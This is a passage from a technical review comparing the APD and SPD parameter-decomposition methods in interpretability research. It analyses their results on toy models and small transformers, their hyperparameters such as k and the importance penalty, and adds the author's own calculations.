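Braun and colleagues tested APD on the model without the hidden identity, which should decompose into one component per column of W. For each column, they measured how well its direction matches that of the closest component, where 1 is a perfect match, and the ratio of the component column's length to the original's.

| Model | Match in direction | Length compared with the original |
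|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The components point in almost exactly the right directions but are 7 to 11 percent too short. Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage and suspect that a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses causes it. Shrinking a component reduces its singular values and therefore the simplicity loss. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this works against the faithfulness loss, which penalizes components that don't add up to the original weights W. The components still add up to W, so the missing part of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues think that each component learns small amounts of other features' mechanisms to reproduce the noise from overlapping features.

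Shrinkage may be worse for frequently active mechanisms. The simplicity loss, which causes the shrinkage, and the minimality loss, which resists it, both act on a component each time APD selects it. The faithfulness loss also resists shrinkage, but it acts with the same strength on every component, however often APD selects it. In a simple model where other components don't compensate, components that APD selects more often therefore shrink more, up to a limit that depends on α and β (own calculation). The experiments couldn't show this because all the features within each test network were equally frequent.

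APD found the directions even though k was lower than the number of active features per input in both models. The small model has 0.25 active features per input, and k was 0.211. The larger one has 2.0, and k was 1, so APD had to leave out half of the active features. However, feature sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and weak features have low attributions. Dropping the weakest half loses only an eighth of the total squared signal (own calculation). A component for one feature can still learn from inputs where the feature is strong, even if APD leaves it out when the feature is weak. Leaving out the component for the identity does more damage, because every feature on that input is then lost.

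The small model was still brittle. To get the published result, Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from APD's components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blame the brittleness on strong interference between the five features, which are represented in two dimensions.

### More functions than neurons

The other main test is the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues call a toy model of compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers, each of which is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. For each number xᵢ, the network should return

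yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

A fixed random matrix first maps the 100 numbers into a space of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this space through an input matrix and adds its results back through an output matrix. The transpose of the fixed matrix then maps everything back to 100 outputs. The direct route around the neurons supplies approximately xᵢ, so the neurons mainly have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

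The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, which works better than the obvious solution of giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the others. It still makes errors, returning about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure that the network relies on its inputs being sparse, which is essential to the usual idea of computation in superposition.

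Braun and colleagues decomposed only the input and output matrices of the neuron layer. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons that the original network uses for that function. When they removed half of the components at random but kept the ones for the active inputs, the output changed only slightly. The error was large when they deliberately included those needed components in the removed half.

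The test also showed that some components held part of a second function, so removing them caused a large error whenever that function was active. In their summary of the work, Braun and colleagues say they suspect that the top-k rule causes this mixing.

In a two-layer version with 25 neurons in each layer, APD had to find components that span both layers. It did, but more of them represented two functions instead of one.

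### When k is too high or too low

With 100 features that are each present 1 percent of the time, an input has one active feature on average. Braun and colleagues allowed an average of k = 1.28 active components per input, so that almost no batch would have more active features than active components. But APD must always use the full number of components, so on some inputs it used several for one function, and training spread the function over them. When they allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable share of the functions.

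Lowering k to 1 reduced this splitting, but more components then represented two complete functions. At k = 1, about half of the batches have more active features than places for active components. A component that computes two functions takes up one place instead of two, which lowers the minimality loss but raises the simplicity loss. APD therefore splits mechanisms when k is too high and merges them when k is too low, and in this network both happened within a 28 percent range of k.

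The trouble arises partly because the number of active features varies from batch to batch, though proportionally less in larger batches. The paper gives a batch size of 256 when explaining its choice of k = 1.28, but 2,048 in the training settings. At 256, a k of 1.28 leaves a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations. At 2,048, a k of 1.10 would leave the same margin with about a third as many unneeded places (own calculation). Larger batches don't help if the researcher left a frequently active mechanism out of the count, because that shortfall is the same in every batch.

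The output matrix may be such a mechanism. If the network uses it as a single block, as SPD later found, it needs this block on 63 percent of inputs. Adding the components for the input matrix gives an average of 1.63 active components per input, more than either value of k allowed (own calculation). This supports Bushnaq and colleagues, who attribute APD's split of the output matrix into 100 parts to a poorly chosen k. Since k was too small for APD to keep the matrix as a single block, the split isn't good evidence that the network doesn't use it as one.

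### Other settings

The total number of components matters less directly, but APD needs more components than the expected number of mechanisms because some die (no training input activates them any more). Braun and colleagues, who knew how many mechanisms to expect, chose to start with 50 components for the 40 features, 130 for the 100 functions and 200 for the two-layer version.

The loss weights varied greatly between experiments, as the table shows. One experiment in the table uses a hand-built network that adds four wave-like functions, each switched on by its own control input 5 percent of the time.

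| Network | Active features per input | k | Minimality weight β | Simplicity weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1.0 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1.0 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| Hand-built, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio of α to β ranges from 0.7 to 10. Braun and colleagues say that not all of these differences came from careful comparisons and that they would expect similar results from more uniform settings. But they also report that finding the right solution often took extensive tuning, especially for the hand-built network. There, small changes in the settings led to very different results, and the decomposition they show is the best of many runs but still has some weights in the wrong component.

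Braun and colleagues found that the loss weights had a large influence and k a somewhat smaller one, while the learning rate, the batch size and the power p made little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues, however, describe APD as very sensitive to k. Both could be right, because the original experiments started from a good guess for k. In a toy model, the researcher knows how many features are active on average, and k only has to be near that number if there are no always-needed mechanisms to count as well. For a language model, nobody knows in advance how many features are active on average or how many mechanisms are always needed. Braun and colleagues had fewer problems with their larger toy models and hoped that the sensitivity would fade with scale, but they considered APD suitable only for toy models as it stood.

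In the two-layer network, Braun and colleagues restricted each component to rank one in each matrix, which helped with both splitting and merging. A component then can't hold two complete functions, so k can be lower without causing merging. Even with k still at 1.28, the restriction almost completely removed the splitting. However, it makes k harder to set when the network always needs a high-rank mechanism. The ten-dimensional identity could no longer fit in one component, and the right k for the model with 40 features would rise from 2.87 to 10.7 (own calculation).

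## Decomposing with learned causal importances: SPD

In APD, a mechanism that is always needed takes up one of k places on nearly every input. SPD instead splits the weights into small pieces and sets no fixed number that can be active at once. It trains a predictor for each piece to estimate how far the network can do without it on a given input, and a penalty pushes these estimates towards "not needed". A piece that every input needs adds to the penalty every time, but it doesn't take a place that another piece could have used.

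### Rank-one pieces and their importances

SPD decomposes each weight matrix W separately, into C subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

C can be larger than the number of rows or columns. A subcomponent contains one number per row and one per column of its matrix, whereas an APD component contains one number for every weight in the network. For the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD's 130 components contain 13 million numbers, while SPD's 200 subcomponents and their predictors contain about 220,000 (own calculation).

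Every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, so SPD needs no simplicity loss. The disadvantage is that SPD splits a larger mechanism, such as the identity, into several subcomponents, which someone then has to group. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by eye in their toy models, where the groups were easy to see.

A subcomponent's causal importance g on an input determines how far SPD may weaken it in a test run. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

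m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. At g = 1 the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays at full strength. At g = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay about the same for every choice of r, with all the subcomponents in all the matrices masked at once.

Testing combinations of ablations matters when a mechanism has a backup. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that a subcomponent can then be causally important even though removing it alone doesn't change the output. If either of two subcomponents is enough for some computation, removing one changes nothing but removing both ruins the output, so SPD can give one of them an importance of 0 but not both. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the output never depends on the mechanism,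 even if it does on every input.

Checking every combination is impossible, so SPD learns to predict the importances. Each subcomponent has its own network, which in most experiments has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and 49 parameters in total (own calculation). The network's only input is the subcomponent's inner activation, v·a, which measures how much of the direction v is present in the activations a. A final step clips the prediction to the range 0 to 1, so an importance can be exactly 0 or 1.

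In the toy model with a hidden identity, the inner activation alone is enough for the predictor. For a column of W, it is proportional to the size of the column's feature, so the predictor only has to learn that zero means the feature is absent. A piece of the identity is needed whenever its inner activation is clearly different from zero. On an empty input, all the inner activations are zero, so even the identity's pieces can have an importance of 0.

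In other networks, one number may not give a predictor enough information. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a predictor sometimes needs information from later layers, and that without it some subcomponents stay active unnecessarily. Mechanisms would then look more frequently active than they are. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar problem in text. If the word "bank" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences can produce the same inner activation, although one matters more for predicting the next word. Christensen and Smith therefore gave the predictors information from other positions in the text, which takes some extra computing time.

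### One training step

The predictors and the subcomponents learn together. For each batch of inputs, SPD goes through these steps:

1. It runs the original network and stores the outputs and the activations that enter each matrix.
2. The predictors turn the inner activations into importances.
3. SPD draws a new r for every subcomponent on every input and calculates the masks.
4. It runs the network with every matrix replaced by the sum of its masked subcomponents. The difference from the original output is the stochastic reconstruction loss.
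5. It repeats this with only one matrix replaced at a time, which gives the layerwise reconstruction loss.
6. It adds the importance penalty and the faithfulness loss, and updates the subcomponents and predictors.

The full loss is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ gᵖ

where the sum covers every subcomponent in every matrix, and the researcher sets p and the three weights β. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD.

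SPD includes a layerwise loss because a run with every subcomponent masked at random is noisy. Replacing one matrix at a time gives a clearer signal about that matrix, and it shouldn't change which decomposition is best, since it is equivalent to setting r = 1 everywhere else. One random draw per step was enough. For the network with 100 functions, a step takes four forward passes, whereas APD needs 100 backward passes, one per output, just to calculate its attributions (own calculation).

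Without the penalty, the predictors could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input. The masked network would then match the original perfectly and nobody would learn anything from it. With the penalty, each importance falls until the masking starts to cause noticeable errors. If a piece contributes an amount s to the output and nothing later hides it, random masking adds an average squared error of

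s² (1 − g)² / 3

so the error is s²/3 when a needed piece has an importance of 0, and it disappears at 1 (own calculation).

Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 would leave training with no gradient beyond those limits. SPD therefore keeps a slope of 0.01 below 0 in the masked runs and above 1 in the penalty. The slope above 1 matters for pieces that are always needed, because the penalty keeps pushing their predictions down even when their importance is already at its maximum. A piece therefore stays at 1 only if the reconstruction losses keep it there.

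### Why an always-needed piece displaces nothing

Each term of the importance penalty depends on only one subcomponent, so raising the importance of an identity piece from 0 to 1 on an input adds β₃ to the loss on that input, whatever the other importances are. In the model with 40 features, an input with three active features can use 3 columns of W and all 10 pieces of the identity, while an input with no active features uses none of them. A researcher who restricted APD to rank-one components would have to know the average number used per input, about 10.7, before training. In SPD, the researcher sets the penalty for each use, and training determines how many subcomponents each input uses.

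The penalty also treats rare and frequent pieces alike. SPD averages both the penalty and the reconstruction error over the inputs, so the trade-off is the same for a piece that matters on 1 percent of inputs as for one that matters on all of them. On each input where the piece matters, an importance of 1 adds a penalty of β₃, and an importance of 0 adds about s²/3 in reconstruction error (own calculation). Frequency multiplies both terms, so it cancels when they are compared. It doesn't cancel in APD, because a frequent mechanism leaves fewer places for others.

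An always-needed mechanism of high rank is easier to lose than one of rank one. When ten perpendicular pieces of an identity pass on a signal, their squared contributions add up to the signal's squared size. Each piece therefore contributes a tenth of that total on average, but incurs the same penalty as a piece that carries a whole signal alone (own calculation). The directions in which the signal is weakest would be lost first. How much rank matters depends on β₃.

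### Results with a hidden identity

Braun and colleagues had used a thought experiment to argue that parameter decomposition wouldn't keep splitting a linear map into more and more specialised pieces. The two toy models with a hidden identity tested this claim, and SPD gave the expected result in both.

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents per matrix in the small model, which has 5 features in 2 dimensions. In W, five subcomponents matched the five columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. In the identity matrix, SPD used two of the 20, and these two add up to the identity. In the larger model, SPD found 40 columns and 10 pieces of the identity.

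The table compares the columns of W with SPD's closest pieces, using the two measures Braun and colleagues used for APD. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Match in direction, SPD | Length ratio, SPD | Length ratio, APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.935 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity | 1.000 | 0.992 | no correct result |
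| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity | 1.000 | 1.031 | no correct result |

SPD does not show the 7 to 11 percent shrinkage seen with APD. In the larger model with an identity, the pieces are instead 3 percent too long, so other subcomponents must cancel a little of each column for the sum to be correct. This small error is the largest among SPD's four results.

These scores apply to W. For the identity, the evidence is that SPD finds the right number of subcomponents and that they sum to the matrix. This is still strong evidence, because many wrong decompositions were possible. For example, SPD could have used one subcomponent per feature and others to cancel the excess, but random masking disrupts that cancellation. SPD can't move the identity's weights into the feature components, as APD can, because each SPD subcomponent is confined to a single matrix.

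The comparison with APD is less informative. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the models with an identity as "unmanageably difficult" for APD, but they give no scores and don't say which values of k they tried. The right k depends on whether APD keeps the identity in one component or splits it into ten, so a short search could easily have missed it.

### The dispute over an output matrix

For the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD and APD disagree about one of the two matrices.

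SPD split the input matrix, which carries the 100 features to the neurons, into 100 subcomponents, one per function. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on a single feature with a value of 0.75, only the matching subcomponent became important. Each subcomponent used almost exactly the same neurons that the original network uses for its function.

The output matrix carries the neurons' results back. APD had split it into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature. SPD reduced its initial 100 subcomponents to 50, and a single feature made many of them important together. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the matrix is one mechanism of rank 50, much like the identity in the toy model, and that APD had split it incorrectly because k was poorly chosen.

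They say that before running SPD, they thought the network could have either a separate output mechanism for each function or a single one for all of them. The right answer wasn't known in advance, so this network can't show that SPD decomposes output matrices correctly, as the hidden identity can for linear maps. Other evidence is needed to support SPD's result here.

Some of this comes from the shape of the output matrix. A piece uvᵀ of that matrix that serves only one function must have no effect when any of the other 99 functions is in use. No ReLU follows the matrix to remove an effect, so v would have to be perpendicular to the neuron activations of all 99 other functions. With only 50 neurons, those 99 sets of activations will normally span all 50 dimensions, so no such direction exists (own calculation). An exact split by function is therefore impossible with any method, and the low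 k in APD explains why it returned an inexact one.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that SPD's decomposition is cleaner. Some of APD's components contained part of a second function, and SPD's masks don't have this problem. They add that each neuron's contribution to each function is closer to the original and shrinks less. We can learn little about the output matrix from this last comparison, because the two papers calculate the contributions differently. For APD, Braun and colleagues multiplied a component's part of the input matrix by the same component's part of the output matrix, so shrinkage in either one lowers the result. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied one subcomponent of the input matrix by the whole output matrix. The close match is good evidence for the 100 input subcomponents, but it would be the same however SPD had split the output matrix.

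Bushnaq and colleagues also argue from theory, saying that the result fits an unpublished mathematical framework for computation in superposition. In the online discussion of their paper, one of the developers said they had once assumed the opposite. An earlier theoretical construction of theirs read out each circuit's result separately, until Linda Linsefors, a researcher who later worked on VPD, showed that this was very noisy. The developers therefore changed their minds for reasons unrelated to SPD's output, which counts in favour of their view. However, the commenter pointed out that this network may not compute in superposition at all, and that its first and last matrices stayed fixed during training, so it could never learn to arrange the interference between features. The theory may therefore not apply to it.

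APD's version has some value too. Ablation tests by Braun and colleagues showed that a split by function works as an approximation, although it failed badly for functions that shared a component. A fair comparison would apply the same random masks to APD's 100 parts and SPD's 50 and measure the errors. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't do this, but they found that when the importance penalty is too strong, SPD also produces about one output piece per feature, with high reconstruction errors.

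Neither side discusses a third possibility, which is to split the output matrix by neuron, with one piece for each of its 50 columns. These pieces sum exactly to the matrix, and each is idle whenever the ReLU sets its neuron to zero. If many neurons are off on a typical input, this split has a lower penalty than 50 pieces that are all on together (own calculation). SPD instead returned pieces that don't line up with anything in particular. Either most neurons are on for most inputs, or training wasn't sensitive enough to find the lower-penalty split. The evidence therefore goes against separate mechanisms for the 100 functions, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the matrix is a single indivisible block.

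It is also uncertain how often the network needs this block. The upper bound calculated earlier was 63 percent of inputs, the share with at least one feature present. But the neurons only have to compute ReLU functions, which are zero for negative values, and half of the features that occur are negative. If the neurons contributed nothing for negative features, the network would need the output matrix on only 39 percent of inputs (own calculation). The published importance plots show only the positive case, because they use single features with a value of 0.75.

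The versions with more layers gave similar results:

| Network | Neurons per layer | Input pieces | Output block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50 | 100, one per function | rank 50 |
| Two layers | 25 | 100 components, one per function, across both layers | rank 50 across both layers |
| Three layers | 17 | 102 components, one per function, across all three | rank 51 across all three |

The ranks of the output blocks equal the total number of neurons, so SPD again kept every direction in the output matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues count the pieces in different layers as one component because they are important on the same inputs. But two unrelated mechanisms, one in each layer, would also meet this criterion if both were important on every input. The evidence that the whole block is always active is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is a single mechanism.

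The results for these larger networks also had flaws. They depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions came out slightly too large, for reasons the developers didn't understand. In the three-layer network, many importances were slightly above 0 even though their subcomponents had little influence on the masked runs, according to *SPD paper report*, the online log of the training runs. Counting every subcomponent with an importance above 0 as active would make these subcomponents look much more frequently used than they are. The log includes a plan to use a higher threshold, such as 0.1, in later plots.

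### Why SPD is less sensitive than APD

SPD decomposed every model that APD had, with less tuning. It also decomposed the identity models and the three-layer network, which APD struggled with. Bushnaq and colleagues offer four hypotheses to explain these improvements.

First, nobody has to choose k. SPD still has the weight β₃, but the developers think the exact value of this weight matters much less than that of k. If there were no batch noise, numerical precision were perfect and inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output, any β₃ above zero would make the correct decomposition the best one. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and in the toy models with superposition the inactive features do have small effects. The β₃ values the developers used also differ by a factor of 600 between their toy models, though part of that difference coincides with a change in p.

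They also point out that SPD trains every subcomponent on almost every input. In APD, a component outside the top k isn't trained to reproduce the output, and this training can start or stop suddenly when the component enters or leaves the top k. In SPD, a subcomponent with an importance of 0 still runs at a random strength between 0 and 1, so training can correct it. This should especially help a mechanism that is always needed, such as the identity. If APD leaves the identity out on an input, the identity can't learn from the resulting error, whereas if SPD wrongly gives a piece of the identity an importance of 0, the error on that same input raises the piece's importance.

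The third explanation is that SPD has no simplicity loss. In APD, this loss shrank the components and so conflicted with the faithfulness loss. SPD penalises importances instead of sizes. The importances can still shrink, but this does much less damage. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.95 may lose up to 5 percent of its strength in a test run, but its weights don't change. By the formula above, the average squared error is less than a thousandth of the squared contribution (own calculation).

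SPD removes components and measures the effect, so it doesn't rely on gradients to estimate which ones matter. APD does, and if those estimates are systematically wrong, it trains the wrong components on the wrong inputs.

All four explanations are plausible, but SPD made all four changes at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test any of them separately. The only way to weigh them is to look at what Braun and colleagues tried with APD:

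- Their version of APD without a fixed k, which penalised attributions instead, worked less well in early tests. Dropping k is therefore probably not enough by itself.
- When they replaced gradients with the effects of ablating components one at a time, they noticed little difference. In toy models, at least, the quality of the attributions may not have been the main problem.
- When they restricted components to rank one in each matrix, the splitting of functions in their two-layer network almost disappeared. SPD has this restriction too, and it isn't one of the four explanations except as a reason for dropping the simplicity loss.

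The third explanation has the most direct support, since the shrinkage disappeared on the same toy models. Even so, it could have had another cause, because Braun and colleagues attributed part of the shrinkage in the 100-function network to the top-k rule.

SPD's robustness is also limited because its random masks test only a sample of all possible ablations and may miss a harmful combination. The toy models didn't reveal this limit. Bushnaq and colleagues later wrote in the VPD paper that no one applying SPD had measured whether the output survives ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

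### Planting a known mechanism in a language model

SPD can't be scored on a language model as it can on toy models, because nobody knows the language model's correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing settings that recover mechanisms already known to be in the network, after inserting some if it has none.

Their two examples happen to differ greatly in how often the model uses the mechanisms. A language model's embedding matrix holds a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and each list should be recovered as a separate mechanism that the model uses only where that word or fragment occurs. An inserted identity matrix should be recovered as a single block that the model uses everywhere. Settings that recover the embedding mechanisms but not the identity matrix would work well for rare mechanisms and poorly for frequent ones.

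Inserting the identity is easy, because it doesn't change what the model computes. The researcher decomposes it along with the other matrices and checks whether there are as many pieces as dimensions, whether they add up to the identity, and whether their importances are near 1 at nearly every position. A failure is harder to interpret. In a model with 768 dimensions, each piece of the identity would carry on average 1/768 of the squared signal but be penalised as heavily as any other piece (own calculation). A value of β₃ that suits specialised mechanisms could therefore be too high for most of the identity. But some of the 768 directions may carry almost no signal, or none that later layers use. The model doesn't need the pieces for those directions, so a count below 768 isn't necessarily an error. To check, the researcher would have to remove the seemingly unneeded directions from the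 original model and see whether its predictions get worse.

A smaller planted mechanism would be easier to judge. An identity restricted to a few directions that the model is known to use would have a definite rank, but the researcher would have to route the rest of the signal around it. A planted rotation followed directly by its inverse would also leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and would test whether two always-needed blocks in neighbouring matrices both survive decomposition.

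No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a language model. In the closest experiment, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They could predict the network's algorithm from its task. Each sequence contains a special marker twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and the network must predict the word that followed the first marker. With two attention layers, it has to do this in two steps. The first layer uses attention to record, at the word after the first marker, that this word follows a marker. The second layer uses attention at the final marker to find the word with this record and copy it.

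SPD found these two steps. Five of the six matrices it decomposed needed a single subcomponent each. The sixth carries the word itself to the end of the sequence. It needed 11 subcomponents, about five of which were active at the relevant position. Christensen and Smith explain that this matrix has to keep 128 possible words apart, which takes more than one dimension. The masked network's outputs stayed very close to the original's, but its first-layer attention pattern did not.

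Every sequence in this experiment needs the whole circuit, but most of the subcomponents matter at only one position in each sequence. They are therefore rarely needed when counted by position, which is how this reference counts for language models. An identity matrix, by contrast, would be needed at every position. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether SPD can recover a known algorithm, but a poor test of how it handles a mechanism in constant use.

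Christensen and Smith also mention an exception that affects any count of active parts in a transformer. An attention layer uses two matrices to compute scores for how much each position draws on the others. If all the subcomponents of these matrices are inactive, the scores are all zero and the layer spreads its attention evenly instead of switching off. A layer that always spreads its attention evenly could therefore be in use at every position while these two matrices have no active subcomponents and an importance penalty of zero.

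They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. SPD kept 96 subcomponents active, and the analysis focused on those active on only one sentence. Any mechanisms that GPT-2 needs for all text would be among the subcomponents active on both sentences, but two sentences are too few to distinguish them from mechanisms for sentences about sport.

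In the later paper *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs and add one high-rank component to handle all other data. Studying large models this way takes less compute. But because the high-rank component is built in from the start, its presence in the result isn't evidence that the method can discover a large, frequently active block by itself.

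## Setting the strength of the importance penalty

A planted mechanism helps a researcher choose SPD's settings only if the researcher knows what each setting does. The most important setting is β₃, the coefficient of the importance penalty. It determines how much each use of a subcomponent adds to the loss. For a single subcomponent, a short calculation gives the importance that training should settle on.

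### One subcomponent at a time

Take an input that needs the subcomponent. Let d be the squared error from removing it completely while everything else stays at full strength, and write b for β₃. SPD's random masks leave the subcomponent at a strength between its importance g and 1, which gives an average error of d(1 − g)²/3. The loss on this input is then

L(g) = d(1 − g)² / 3 + b gᵖ

and the best importance is the one that makes this smallest (own calculation):

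- For p = 1, g = 1 − 3b/(2d), which reaches 0 when b is at least 2d/3.
- For p = 2, g = d/(d + 3b), which becomes small when b is large but never reaches 0.

Only the ratio of b to d matters. The table also includes p = 0.4, the final value in VPD's training. The answer for that value has to be found by numerical search (own calculation).

| b divided by d | Best g, p = 2 | Best g, p = 1 | Best g, p = 0.4 |
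|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.4, the importance stays fairly high until b is about 0.35d, then drops from 0.75 to 0 in one step. At p = 2, it decreases gradually.

As before, the subcomponent's frequency cancels out of all these formulas. The penalty therefore removes mechanisms that have a small effect each time the network uses them, but keeps a constantly used mechanism if its effect per use is large.

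The formulas also quantify the risk from high rank. If removing a whole signal raises the loss by D, each of r perpendicular pieces that share it equally has d = D/r. With p = 1, the importance of each piece of a ten-dimensional identity reaches 0 once b is 0.067D, whereas the importance of a rank-one piece carrying the same signal reaches 0 only at 0.67D (own calculation).

### Where the calculation breaks down

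The formulas assume that each subcomponent's error is separate from the others'. This fails when a signal passes through several matrices in series, as in the toy model with a hidden identity, where a feature goes through W, the identity and Wᵀ. If we treat these as three rank-one pieces, all with an importance of 0, strengthening one achieves little because the other two still weaken the signal. With p = 1 and b = 0.25d, all three can get stuck at 0 with a loss of 0.79d, even though importances of about 0.8 would lower the loss to 0.68d (own calculation).

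SPD's layerwise loss helps here because it keeps the other matrices at full strength, so repairing one piece lowers the loss even if the other pieces are not repaired. With three matrices and SPD's usual weights, this effect is enough to free the three pieces in this example (own calculation). This may be a second reason the layerwise loss works, besides its lower noise. The effect should matter most for an always-needed mechanism, since every feature's signal depends on that mechanism.

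Errors can also add up within one matrix. Suppose ten pieces each supply a tenth of the same output. Removing one causes an error of only D/100, so the formula for p = 1 would set its importance to 0 once b exceeds 0.0067D. But random masking weakens all ten at once, and because their errors point the same way, they add before squaring. The pieces then keep importances above 0 until b reaches 0.052D, about eight times higher (own calculation). Judging a block's pieces by removing them one at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the value of b at which the block is lost.

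A third assumption is that the predictor can output the best g for each input. This fails for the repeated word in Christensen and Smith's example, especially in attention layers, where later positions may attend to one occurrence and ignore the other. If the predictor can't distinguish between a group of inputs and only a fraction q of them need the subcomponent, d effectively becomes qd. When only one of two identical words matters, the importance therefore falls to 0 at b = d/3 instead of 2d/3 (own calculation). Frequency does matter in this case, but it favours frequent mechanisms, because q is 1 when every input needs the subcomponent.

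Language models need a different error measure, the KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities. It grows roughly with the square of a small change but not of a large one, so the formulas are only a rough guide for these models.

### SPD's sweep

Bushnaq and colleagues tried five values of β₃ on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. For each value, they switched on one feature at a time and plotted the importance of every subcomponent.

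At the two lowest penalty strengths, several subcomponents of the input matrix became important for the same feature. At the middle strength, SPD gave the result described earlier, with one input subcomponent per function and 50 output subcomponents that act together. At the two highest strengths, the importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction errors were high. The output matrix also split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature, many of which had small importances for other features.

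The single-subcomponent formula predicts that the output block should degrade first. For a feature of 0.75, the neurons supply about 0.45 of the output. Losing this contribution causes a squared error of about 0.0020, averaged over 100 outputs. An input piece carries the whole contribution, while 50 output pieces sharing it equally each account for about 0.00004 of the error. With p = 2, as in the paper, these values give the following importances (own calculation).

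| β₃ | Input piece | One of 50 output pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.00001, the published setting | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The same reasoning may explain the splitting. At the published setting, replacing the 50 shared pieces with one dedicated piece would lower the total loss if it added less than about 14 percent of the whole contribution's squared error. At ten times that setting, the limit is 25 percent (own calculation). So a strong penalty could plausibly make an inaccurate split the best solution.

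### Masks below zero

However, Bushnaq and colleagues report in an appendix to the VPD paper that the splitting largely disappeared when they stopped masks from going below zero.

Negative masks were possible because SPD passes its predictions through a leaky hard sigmoid, which in the masked runs keeps a slope of 0.01 below 0 instead of clipping them to 0. A prediction of −50 therefore became an importance of −0.5, and the mask could fall anywhere between −0.5 and 1. A subcomponent with a negative mask subtracts what it would normally add.

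Scaling a subcomponent below zero is harmless if it has no influence on the output, which is why the developers allowed it. But if it has a slight influence, training can take advantage of the negative range. The subcomponent's average strength under random masking is one half at an importance of 0 but zero at −1, so at −1 its unwanted contributions cancel out over many runs (own calculation). The penalty counts negative importances as 0, so it doesn't discourage this cancellation.

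Negative importances would help a false split of the output matrix pass the random masking test. The matrix has no exact split into 100 separate functions, so the pieces for absent features must interfere with the output, and random masking should expose this interference. Negative importances weaken the test by removing the average part of the interference. This explanation is an inference from the formulas; Bushnaq and colleagues say only that negative masks caused instabilities.

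VPD clips importances at 0 when it runs the network, but still uses the slope of 0.01 when it calculates the updates. This is called a straight-through estimator. It does this only when the update would raise the importance, so a subcomponent can recover from 0 but its prediction doesn't keep drifting downwards.

The splitting in SPD's sweep is therefore partly an artefact of the implementation, which weakens the evidence that a strong penalty breaks up always-needed blocks. The shrinkage, however, affects importances between 0 and 1, where the old and new sigmoids are identical, so clipping the masks shouldn't fix it. A researcher who finds one output piece per feature should check for negative masks before changing β₃.

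### Why any positive coefficient would work in theory

The formulas show why Bushnaq and colleagues could claim that any β₃ above zero is enough under ideal conditions. A subcomponent with d = 0 gets an importance of 0 for any positive b, while one with d above 0 gets an importance close to 1 if b is small enough. Reconstruction is then nearly perfect, and the remaining loss is the number of subcomponents in use times b.

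In superposition, inactive mechanisms have small effects on the output, called interference, so their d is slightly above 0. With p = 1, b must be more than two-thirds of the interference's d to remove it, and less than two-thirds of the d of the weakest mechanism worth keeping. If interference is a tenth as large as a full-strength signal, its squared error is a hundredth as large, which leaves a wide range of suitable values for b. But a real feature at a tenth of full strength has the same d as the interference, so no value of b can keep the feature and remove the interference (own calculation).

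The coefficient therefore also affects how frequent a mechanism appears to be. In the small toy model, β₃ is 0.003 and p is 1. If the squared error is averaged over the five outputs, the loss is lowest when a feature smaller than about 0.15 gets an importance of 0. SPD would then count a column of W as active on 4.25 percent of inputs, although its feature is present on 5 percent (own calculation).

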